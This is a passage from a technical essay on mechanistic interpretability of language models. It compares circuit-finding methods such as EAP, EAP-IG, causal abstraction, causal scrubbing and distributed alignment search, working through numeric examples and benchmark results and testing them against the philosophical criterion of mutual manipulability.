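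EAP-IG, one of the two methods Li and Subramani used to find their circuits, reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂M/∂e

In the example, if e moves evenly from 0 to 2 and m is 5, the gradients are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.2, which gives an estimate of −2.4, much closer to the true −3. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which introduced the method, blends the two prompts' token vectors to get the intermediate points. No real prompt contains a token halfway between "key" and "keys", so these intermediate runs don't satisfy the matching condition, even though the two end points do.

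Attention causes a different kind of error, according to Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so removing attention from one token shifts it to others. If two tokens carry the same information and share the attention equally, removing either one leaves the head's output unchanged. Let aⱼ be the score that determines attention to token j, sⱼ the resulting weight, and gⱼ the rate at which the model's output z changes with that weight. Then:

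∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the tokens with substantial weights have the same g, the differences vanish and so does the gradient. A better approximation would not help, because a real patch to a single score would also have no effect. The scores' influence appears only when both are changed together.

Gradient estimates can also count an influence twice. Suppose a head multiplies an input of 3 by 4 to get its query and by 5 to get its key. The attention score is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting the input to zero removes all 180. The gradient estimate adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, which gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360. Edin and colleagues correct for this by halving the gradient, which they acknowledge is crude when a component affects the query and the key unequally.

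These errors affect the resulting circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects, and EAP's had a lower one. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP layer. For indirect objects, measured by logit difference, circuits from both approximations levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patches quickly passed 0.8. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, advises treating such rankings as proposals to check with real interventions.

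### Where the top-down half comes in

EAP's formula multiplies two factors that correspond to the two halves of mutual manipulability. The difference e_corrupted − e_clean is how much the connection changes when the prompt changes, which is what a top-down experiment measures. The gradient is how sensitive the output is to the connection, which is a small bottom-up experiment. Scoring with paired inputs therefore includes the top-down half, as a real patch does, but the pipeline passes on only the product of the two factors.

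Changing the replacement value changes the first factor, as the earlier three-component network shows. Its output is y = 3AK − 1, where A and S both equal the input and K is always 1. The table gives the estimated effect of replacing each component's value when the input is 1.

| Component | Gradient | Paired input | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (carries the input to the output) | 3 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
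| S (sterile effect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K (standing condition) | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

With zero ablation, the first factor is just the size of the activation, so the pipeline can't distinguish K from A and loses its top-down half. Mean ablation keeps a weaker version of that half, which doesn't isolate the subject's number.

Conmy and colleagues found a related risk when they ran the search methods on "reset" networks, which lack the trained model's ability to continue repeated sequences. All the methods did better on the trained network, but two older ones could still improve their apparent circuits in a reset network when they replaced activations with zeros. Zeros do have an advantage if the researcher wants the circuit to include standing conditions. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with activations from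 paired inputs.

### A pipeline step by step

For agreement, a typical pipeline with paired inputs runs as follows.

| Step | What the researcher does | Part of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Choose pairs and a measure | Pair "The keys" with "The key" and score "are" against "is" | Prepares CR2\* |
| Run both prompts | Store all activations and check the model's answers | CR2\*, if the model answers correctly |
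| Score each connection | Patch singular values into the plural run, or estimate the result | CR1i, with real values at the patched connection |
| Select | Apply a threshold or keep the top k | None |
| Evaluate the circuit | Corrupt every connection outside it and measure faithfulness | None for any single part |
| Remove the circuit (optional) | Corrupt the circuit and leave the rest intact | CR1i for the whole set |

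Researchers can easily neglect to check whether the model answers the prompts correctly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that uses only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Up to a quarter of the model's answers can still be wrong under that rule, unless the researcher also filters individual prompts.

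Selection determines the final circuit but involves no experiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that high patching scores for every member of a circuit don't replace a test of minimality.

The faithfulness test is closer to stimulation when it uses paired inputs, because everything outside the circuit then carries evidence for "is" and only the circuit can change the answer to "are". But the circuit still receives its signal through a plural prompt.

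Some studies do remove the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues did so for all 75 of their circuits, and accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and to at most 0.44% for the rest. Each circuit also outperformed 100 random subgraphs with the same number of connections. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, and removing other sets of 20 did less damage. The study then deleted the circuit and repeated the search on what remained, but found no strong backup. This second search is a good control for redundancy and requires only another run of the pipeline.

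### The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for these methods. Its circuit-localisation track uses four kinds of task: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the ARC science questions. It tests GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each on the tasks it can do reasonably well.

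If m(C) is the logit difference with everything outside circuit C patched from the paired prompt, m(∅) the value with everything patched, and m(N) the full model's value, then faithfulness is:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] ÷ [m(N) − m(∅)]

Each method produces circuits of increasing size, starting at 0.1% of the connections. The benchmark calculates two scores from the resulting curve. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as for a method whose circuits always match the model, but its CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. CPR is useful for finding components that help performance, and CMD for explaining what the model does.

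The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for indirect objects. The last column below shows how often a method ranks a connection from that circuit above one outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5. The other columns show CMD.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Llama-3.1, hard ARC | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
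| Real patch of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, paired inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across both scores. Real patching, which the approximations are meant to imitate, did very well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because they could run it on fewer examples, and partly because patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

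Paired inputs, the version that contains the top-down half, gave better CMD scores than mean ablation. But the benchmark also evaluates circuits with paired inputs, which Mueller and colleagues acknowledge gives that version an advantage. On the known circuit, where the answer doesn't depend on any ablation, EAP with mean ablation did slightly better than EAP with paired inputs. This is only one small model, but it suggests that part of the advantage comes from using the same intervention to find a circuit and to evaluate it.

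Scores have improved since. In the 2025 shared task, a combination of four methods raised CPR for GPT-2 on indirect objects from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another entry kept only connections whose scores had a consistent sign across resamples of the training data. It reached a CMD of 0.02 on the same task, but did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 (0.45 against 0.14). Edin and colleagues raised average CPR from 1.56 to 2.13 with their corrected gradients, while CMD stayed about the same, so their method is evidently better at finding connections that help the right answer, but its circuits don't match the full model any more closely.

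### Checks for necessity and specificity

Automated pipelines let researchers test every connection in a model, judge components as a set, and state exactly how much faithfulness each increase in circuit size adds. Mutual manipulability covers none of this. The standard pipeline ends with a faithfulness score, but two systems from 2026 add further checks.

Khadka's system, MechRL, uses reinforcement learning to train a program that removes connections from GPT-2 small, rewarding it for making the circuit smaller while keeping it faithful. After training on twelve variants of three tasks, the program found circuits for seven new tasks. Removing these circuits left faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviour depends on them. Random subgraphs of the same size scored 0.00. Six of the tasks had published circuits, and the program recovered every named component in four of them, 11 of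 12 in the fifth and 7 of 8 in the sixth.

Khadka calls the comparison with random subgraphs a test of specificity, but like the random controls in ablation studies, it doesn't involve other tasks. The recovery figures are more independent, since people found those components without using this reward. But they are hard to interpret without knowing how many other heads the circuits contain, and some circuits are large. On the agreement task, the best version had 440 connections, while ACDC reached a similar faithfulness with 163. ACDC's circuits were smaller on nine of the ten tasks where Khadka compared them.

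Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, do test other tasks. They define "kill" as the share of the behaviour lost when a researcher patches the circuit, relative to patching every candidate component. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill on the target) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

Suppose patching an agreement circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on agreement and 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 on four other tasks. If we count the negative value as zero, the average damage to the other tasks is 0.4, so the net is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

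The search method JuntaLearner patches sets of attention heads, starting with large sets and shrinking them. It can also hold later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate. Without this control, removing the name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.14 and removing their backups lowered it by 0.74, which makes the backups look more important. With later heads held fixed, removing the name movers lowered it by 1.16 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.60.

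They compared methods on five tasks in three models, with extra weight on small circuits. The table gives the averages over all fifteen combinations.

| Method | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Real patch of each head | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner barely beats patching one head at a time, though on Llama-3.1 8B it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. The new measures matter more than the new method. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods' kill scores on four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because it tended to rank the same heads highest across tasks. The net score is still an average, so a circuit can score well even if it severely disrupts one other task, as long as it leaves three intact.

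Neither system tests stimulation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried adding restoring patches to the search and found that breaking patches alone worked at least as well. However, they judged the results by faithfulness, kill and net. All three measures start from the clean prompt and corrupt part of the network, so they don't test whether switching a component on by hand produces the behaviour.

Neither system determines what the components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that this step still largely depends on human analysis, and proposes a benchmark for agents that attempt it. A 163-connection circuit for subject-verb agreement shows where information about the subject's number may travel, but a researcher would get the same list of connections whether the model counted nouns, copied a plural marker or looked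 up each noun separately.

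## Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

A list of connections can show which parts of a network affect an answer, but an explanation also has to say what each part does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. Ablating, patching or steering a component can establish that it is relevant, but the same effect may be consistent with several different roles. In their example, a zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when neuroscientists briefly silence a certain brain region, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts circuits further along, so it is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

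Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation a component supposedly performs, then work out which later quantities an intervention should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. Causal abstraction turns this into a formal test. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, claims that certain sets of components carry its variables, and checks whether the algorithm correctly predicts the effects of patching those components. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces an early version of the method to 2020, when researchers used it to study how transformers determine whether one sentence follows from another in examples with negation.

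### An algorithm, a network and an alignment

A causal model consists of variables, the possible values of each, and a rule that computes each variable from others. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the other variables in order. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant. A short program and a large network both fit this description, so a researcher can intervene on each and compare the results.

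Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no otherwise. If we write each object as 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm is:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise
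- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

They also built a small network by hand that does the task. Its first hidden layer has four units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the other pair. The next layer computes max(0, d₁ − d₂), max(0, d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

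y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

If y is 0, the answer is yes. When exactly one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is no. When neither matches, the expression inside the brackets is −1.98, so y is 0.

An alignment assigns each variable X in the algorithm a set of network units, Π_X, and a map, π_X, that translates the activations of those units into a value of X. The sets can't overlap, and some units may belong to none of them. Here, B₁ is assigned h₁ and h₂, and its map gives 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they aren't. B₂ is assigned h₃ and h₄ with the same kind of map, and C is assigned y.

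*Causal Abstraction* proves that every alignment is a combination of three simplifications: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. This alignment uses all three to reduce thirteen variables to seven. It ignores the second hidden layer, merges h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and treats the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "unequal".

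Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, i for an intervention on the aligned units and ω(i) for its translation into an intervention on the algorithm. If τ translates all the network's values into the algorithm's, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when, for every such i:

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

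### Patching the network and the algorithm together

An interchange intervention is the patch described earlier, applied to a set of units. In causal abstraction, the researcher also makes the corresponding change to the algorithm. If the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source input is (1, 0, 1, 1), the researcher copies h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run, and does the same with B₁ in the algorithm.

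| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No | 1, 0 | No |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | No | 0, 1 | No |
| Base, patched from source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes | 0, 0 | Yes |

The patched run combines an unequal first pair from the source with an unequal second pair from the base, so the algorithm predicts "yes", and the network outputs "yes". Neither input produces that answer by itself. The normalised patching effect would be undefined here, because it divides by the difference between the two unaltered outputs, which is zero. An algorithm can still predict the patched output, because it specifies what the units carry.

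Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the two answers agree. For a variable X aligned with the set Π, over n pairs of a base b and a source s:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[L(b, Π ← Π(s)) = H(b, X ← X(s))]

The term 1[…] is 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. Researchers can also patch several sets at once, each from its own source.

The researcher can run this test without knowing the map π_X, because the source input supplies both the activations for the network and the value for the algorithm. The researcher only has to name the set of units. *Causal Abstraction* describes how to recover the map afterwards, by matching the units' activations on each input with the variable's value on the same input. If two inputs give the units the same activations but give the variable different values, no such map exists and the proposed alignment was wrong.

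The equality network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source inputs. With the alignment above, the network and the algorithm agree on all 256. The table shows what happens if a researcher aligns B₁ with something else. The last column covers only the pairs for which the algorithm predicts that the patch will change the answer.

| Units aligned with B₁ | Agreement, all 256 pairs | Agreement, 128 pairs with a predicted change |
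|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 100% | 100% |
| h₁ alone | 69% | 50% |
| A unit with no effect on the output | 50% | 0% |

A completely irrelevant unit achieves 50% accuracy here because half of the patches shouldn't change the output, so that score isn't evidence of partial success. The definition lets researchers choose the pairs, so a reported accuracy means little without the accuracy of an irrelevant set of units on the same pairs.

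### Is the standard stronger than mutual manipulability?

Suppose that interchange intervention accuracy is perfect over all pairs of inputs, including those where the base and source are the same. The network then gives the same answer as the algorithm both with and without a patch. If copying X from some source into some base changes the algorithm's answer, the corresponding patch must change the network's answer too. As with any successful patch, this means that the aligned set passes both halves of mutual manipulability.

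The argument holds only if X affects the algorithm's output. A researcher could add a fourth variable to the equality algorithm, "are all four objects identical?", that no later step uses. This variable would score 100% when aligned with any units that don't influence the network's output, because the interventions would never change the algorithm's answer or the network's. Accuracy compares only final answers, whereas the full definition of causal abstraction also requires the intermediate values to match. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines an even stricter relation, in which each rule of the algorithm must agree with the part of the network that carries it out, but leaves open how often real examples would meet it.

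Mutual manipulability does not imply high accuracy in return, because a set can be relevant without playing the proposed role. Suppose someone claims that h₁ and h₂ carry the first object, x₁, and that a later part of the network compares it with x₂. This algorithm gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. Under it, h₁ and h₂ also respond to the input and affect the output, so no ablation or recording that only establishes their relevance could count against it. But it fails on the patch above. The first object is 1 in both inputs, so the algorithm predicts that copying x₁ from the source will leave the answer at no, whereas the network's answer is yes. Over all 256 pairs, the algorithm matches the network only half the time, which is what it would score if the patched units did nothing.

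Causal abstraction is less strict in one respect, though, because it allows a set to include units that have no effect on the answer. If we add a fifth unit to the first hidden layer that copies x₁ and sends nothing onward, and include it in the set for B₁, all 256 patches give the same answers as before, so accuracy stays at 100%. Testing the unit by itself would reveal the problem, since changing it doesn't change the answer. Under Craver's rule as written, the unit would then be undecided, because it does respond to the input. To ensure that every member of a set belongs to the mechanism, a researcher has to remove units one at a time and repeat the test, much as Wang and colleagues did when they tested their circuit for minimality.

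Judging components as a set helps with redundancy, because a researcher can align one variable with two heads that back each other up and patch both heads together. Causal abstraction is therefore a stronger test than mutual manipulability of what a group of components does, but a weaker test of whether each component in the group is needed.

Perfect accuracy is rare outside networks built by hand, but a partial score can still show that the set of components is relevant to the behaviour. Suppose that, for every pair tested, the algorithm predicts a changed answer and the unpatched model answers correctly. A single success then means that a patch changed the output, which is enough to show that the set is relevant on some prompts. To show that the set plays the proposed role, the prediction has to succeed nearly every time.

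### Testing the indirect-object algorithm on GPT-2

*Circuit Condensation* applies this test to Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. It aligns an intermediate variable, the signal about the repeated name, with the S-inhibition heads that feed the name movers. It aligns the output variable with the name movers. It tests 200 pairs of prompts with each of three random seeds.

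The study compared three versions of the network: unmodified GPT-2, a circuit that an ordinary automated search found in GPT-2, with its weights unchanged, and a "condensed" circuit. The condensed circuit was made by repeatedly removing weak connections and training a small add-on to the model to reproduce the original outputs through the remaining connections. All three versions used the same alignment.

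| What the researcher patched | Unmodified GPT-2 | Circuit, weights unchanged | Condensed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.930 |
| Heads with no published role | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Sham test on a different task | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The controls scored near zero, so a model that kept its original answer after every patch would evidently score about 0 here, not 0.5. The score of 0.645 is therefore far above chance.

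The result for the name movers is nearly perfect but not very informative. These heads write the chosen name almost directly into the output, so copying their activity from another prompt should produce that prompt's answer, whatever algorithm chose it. Patching the S-inhibition heads is a harder test, because the name movers still have to use the copied signal correctly. In unmodified GPT-2, the prediction failed in about 35% of pairs. The three seeds gave scores between 0.640 and 0.650, so chance variation between seeds does not explain the failures.

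The algorithm may be wrong, or the alignment may be incomplete. He and colleagues usually did obtain the source prompt's answer when they patched the whole outputs of three of these heads. *Circuit Condensation* patches connections, and its intermediate variable covers the S-inhibition signal only as it enters the name movers. The same heads also influence other heads, including the backup name movers, which may have kept promoting the original name. If so, Wang and colleagues were largely right about what the signal does, but the alignment left out some of its routes.

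The condensed circuit's score of 0.930 comes from a model with altered weights, so it can't confirm the algorithm in the original GPT-2. The score may be higher than the ordinary circuit's because training removed competing routes, and the difference in size probably contributes too. After being cut to the same number of connections, the ordinary circuit could no longer do the task in two of the three seeds. In the third, it scored 0.845 and the condensed circuit scored 0.965, a smaller gap than in the table.

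### Causal scrubbing

A researcher can also test an algorithm by making only the changes that it says should not matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a systematic way to do this in 2022. As before, the researcher matches the steps of an algorithm with parts of a network. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

1. Take an input and look at each part that feeds the output.
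2. If the hypothesis gives the part a role, choose another input at random on which the algorithm's variable has the same value, and use that input to compute the part's activation.
3. If the hypothesis says the part is unimportant, take its activation from any random input.
4. Repeat this for the parts that feed each of those parts, all the way back to the inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, causal scrubbing should not reduce the network's performance. In the equality network, for example, the inputs (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both have an unequal first pair, but h₁ and h₂ are (1, 0) on one and (0, 1) on the other. Causal scrubbing would exchange these activations, and the answer would stay the same. If the units instead represented the first object, the exchange could change the answer.

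Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers claimed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks whether any closing parenthesis lacks an earlier match. The researchers then added details about where those heads get their information. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, the hypothesis scored 88% with details about the first two heads, 84% with details about the third, and 72% with both.

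A simple account of induction in a two-layer model recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other routes for information. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found, in the path-patching test described earlier, that the simplest account of induction left out much of the mechanism. Redwood Research gave up interpretability a few months after this work, and one of its researchers later wrote that it did so because of these disappointing results.

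Causal scrubbing is stricter than a single interchange intervention in that it randomises everything the hypothesis leaves out. A researcher who patches only h₁ and h₂ learns nothing about whether the rest of the network follows the algorithm. But scrubbing never makes a change that should alter the answer if the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters would therefore pass automatically, since it permits no exchanges. Interchange interventions can test whether the answer changes when the hypothesis predicts it should, so it makes sense to use both methods.

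Scrubbing can also make an incomplete hypothesis look more accurate than it is. For example, if a hypothesis about indirect objects omits the negative name movers, scrubbing replaces their activity with activity from random inputs. This may improve performance and hide the omission.

### Inputs that always agree

Redwood Research also points out that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data. A small example shows that causal abstraction has the same weakness. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ into a hidden unit h and copies h into the output. It copies x₂ into another unit, which has no effect on the output. Suppose the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

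An algorithm with three variables in a chain, where Y₁ determines Y₂ and Y₂ determines Y₃, can be aligned with the network by matching Y₁ to x₂, Y₂ to h and Y₃ to the output. The algorithm gives the right values on both permitted inputs and correctly predicts the result of every intervention on h. For instance, if the input is (0, 0) and a researcher sets h to 1, both the network and the algorithm output 1. The alignment therefore passes, although it presents x₂ as the cause of the output when x₂ has no effect on it. On the input (1, 0), which is not permitted, the network outputs 1 but the algorithm predicts 0.

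One reply is that the explanation is acceptable for the inputs it covers. No method can guarantee anything about untested inputs, because for any network someone could build another that behaves identically on the tested inputs and differently on a new one. On this view, an explanation should include the conditions under which it holds, in this case "provided x₁ = x₂".

That condition would make the predictions correct, but it would not make x₂ the cause. We look inside the network to find out how it produces the output, and even on the permitted inputs it copies x₁. This objection seems right to me as a claim about mechanism, and mutual manipulability explains why. Changing x₂ alone would show that it makes no difference to the output, but the restriction on inputs rules out that experiment. The restriction doesn't prevent the equivalent test on a hidden unit, because a researcher can patch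 the unit directly. If someone aligned Y₂ with the unit that copies x₂, patching that unit would leave the output unchanged, and the algorithm's prediction would fail.

Language researchers can easily run into this problem. If every prompt in a study of agreement begins "These keys" or "This key", an algorithm that reads grammatical number from the first word would pass the same tests as one that reads it from the noun. To separate them, the researcher has to include ungrammatical prompts such as "These key", or use nouns after "the", which has the same form in the singular and plural.

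The equality network's accuracy also depends on which inputs are permitted. It is always right when the objects are 0 or 1, but it can fail if they can be any numbers. For example, (200, 0, 1, 0) contains two unequal pairs, so the answer should be yes. But d₁ is 200 and d₂ is 1, so y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and the network answers no. It fails whenever the difference within one unequal pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other. A perfect score on binary inputs does not reveal this, but anyone who reads the weights can work it out.

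### What it takes to implement a computation

Geiger and colleagues think causal abstraction explains what it means for a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement a computation. On their account, a researcher may redescribe the network in new variables before aligning it with an algorithm, as long as the change is reversible. The network implements the algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some such redescription.

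They show how permissive this can be with a circuit that does the equality task using two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁, so it is a sterile effect, and patching it alone never changes the answer.

However, we can recover the original algorithm's B₂ from this circuit, because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. If we redescribe the circuit in terms of B₁ and B₂, changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed means flipping both D₁ and D₂. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), D₁ goes from 1 to 0 and D₂ from 0 to 1, so the output becomes yes, as it does in the algorithm. Under this description the circuit implements the algorithm, even though it never uses its record of whether the first pair matches.

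Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a widespread intuition that such a circuit doesn't really work by the algorithm. They also discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that generalizes the problem. If any reversible redescription is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The assumptions are roughly that the network is large enough and that its layers lose little information.

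They accept this consequence and distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. Every redescription that works lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm specifies, which is all that a purely causal account of implementation requires. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the equality algorithm should also succeed with up and down arrows, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. An algorithm that fits the tested cases only through a contrived redescription gives no reason to expect similar success in new cases.

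There is some evidence that language models can meet the higher standard. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, which found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helps predict the model's behaviour on variants of a task. In one case, the task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants stated the price in a different currency.

Other philosophers reject parts of this account. Gualtiero Piccinini, Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi deny that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Jerry Fodor held that there is no computation without representation, and Michael Rescorla has argued that many computations in cognitive science depend on what a system's states represent. On that view, a system can match a computation's causal structure without implementing it. Nicholas Shea would allow claims about representation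 only where the representations help explain how a system generalises. Geiger and colleagues find this restriction sensible for predicting new cases, but they treat it as a condition on good explanation, not on implementation.

The permissive account is too weak by itself to settle the narrower question of whether a component belongs to a mechanism, because it lets a sterile effect count as a working part. But we can't simply ban the redescription. Geiger and others examined a network trained to do the equality task and found no set of individual neurons that carried B₁ or B₂. They found the algorithm only after rotating a hidden layer's activation space so that each variable corresponded to a combination of neurons. Stanford AI Lab notes that researchers who test alignments by hand have to guess which ones to try and may miss a structure that is there.

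## Learned subspaces and the risk of overfitting the test

Rotation helps because a network can spread one variable over several neurons and use each neuron for several variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that swapping neurons between runs assumes each variable has its own set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how a correct hypothesis can fail the swapping test only because this assumption is false.

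The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 1.88. Suppose a researcher claims that h₁ carries x₁, and copies h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm predicts yes, since both inputs now count as 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers no. If the researcher first rotates the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x₁. Copying that coordinate from the source makes the network answer yes, as predicted.

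### Distributed alignment search

In this network the right rotation is obvious from the weights. In a language model it isn't, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by gradient descent, in a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses a place in the network, an algorithm with a variable X, and a number of coordinates k. Each patch then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the base and the source, and store the activation vectors h_b and h_s.
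2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model carry on from there.

With k = 1, this changes the activation along a single direction v of length 1:

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

At first R is arbitrary and the patches do nothing useful. Training adjusts R, while the model's own weights stay fixed, so that the patched model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If H(b, X ← X(s)) is the algorithm's answer on the base after X takes its value from the source, the quantity to minimise is:

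loss(R) = −Σ log p(H(b, X ← X(s)) | base b, patched from s using R)

The sum is over many pairs of base and source inputs. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023).

Geiger and colleagues got perfect scores on two tasks, the equality task and an entailment task. In the entailment task, a fine-tuned language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, and the variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis split the learned subspace for this variable into two parts that each identified just one of the words. The network had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them, although the score for the relation was 100%. The equality network's subspace did not split in this way.

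Training optimizes agreement between the patched network and the algorithm, which is also what interchange intervention accuracy measures. A researcher who patches attention heads one by one in GPT-2 small tests only 144 heads, all fixed in advance. But a direction in that model's residual stream has 767 free parameters, and training sets all of them to make the test succeed. A good score may therefore mean that the search found a variable the model uses, or only that it found a way to push the model towards the required answers.

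### A direction that passes both halves by accident

Like any other patch, a patch along a direction changes the output only if the direction both responds to the input and influences the output, which are the two halves of mutual manipulability. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can meet these conditions by combining two different directions, one that responds to the input and another that influences the output.

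In a simple example, a layer's state is two numbers, (u, w), and the layer contributes w to the output. The number u tracks the input (1 on the base prompt, −1 on the source prompt), but nothing later in the network uses it. Changing w would change the output, but w is 0 on every prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the u direction disconnected and the w direction dormant, and neither belongs to the mechanism.

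Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The base state (1, 0) has the value 1/√2 along v and the source state (−1, 0) has −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 times v:

(1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

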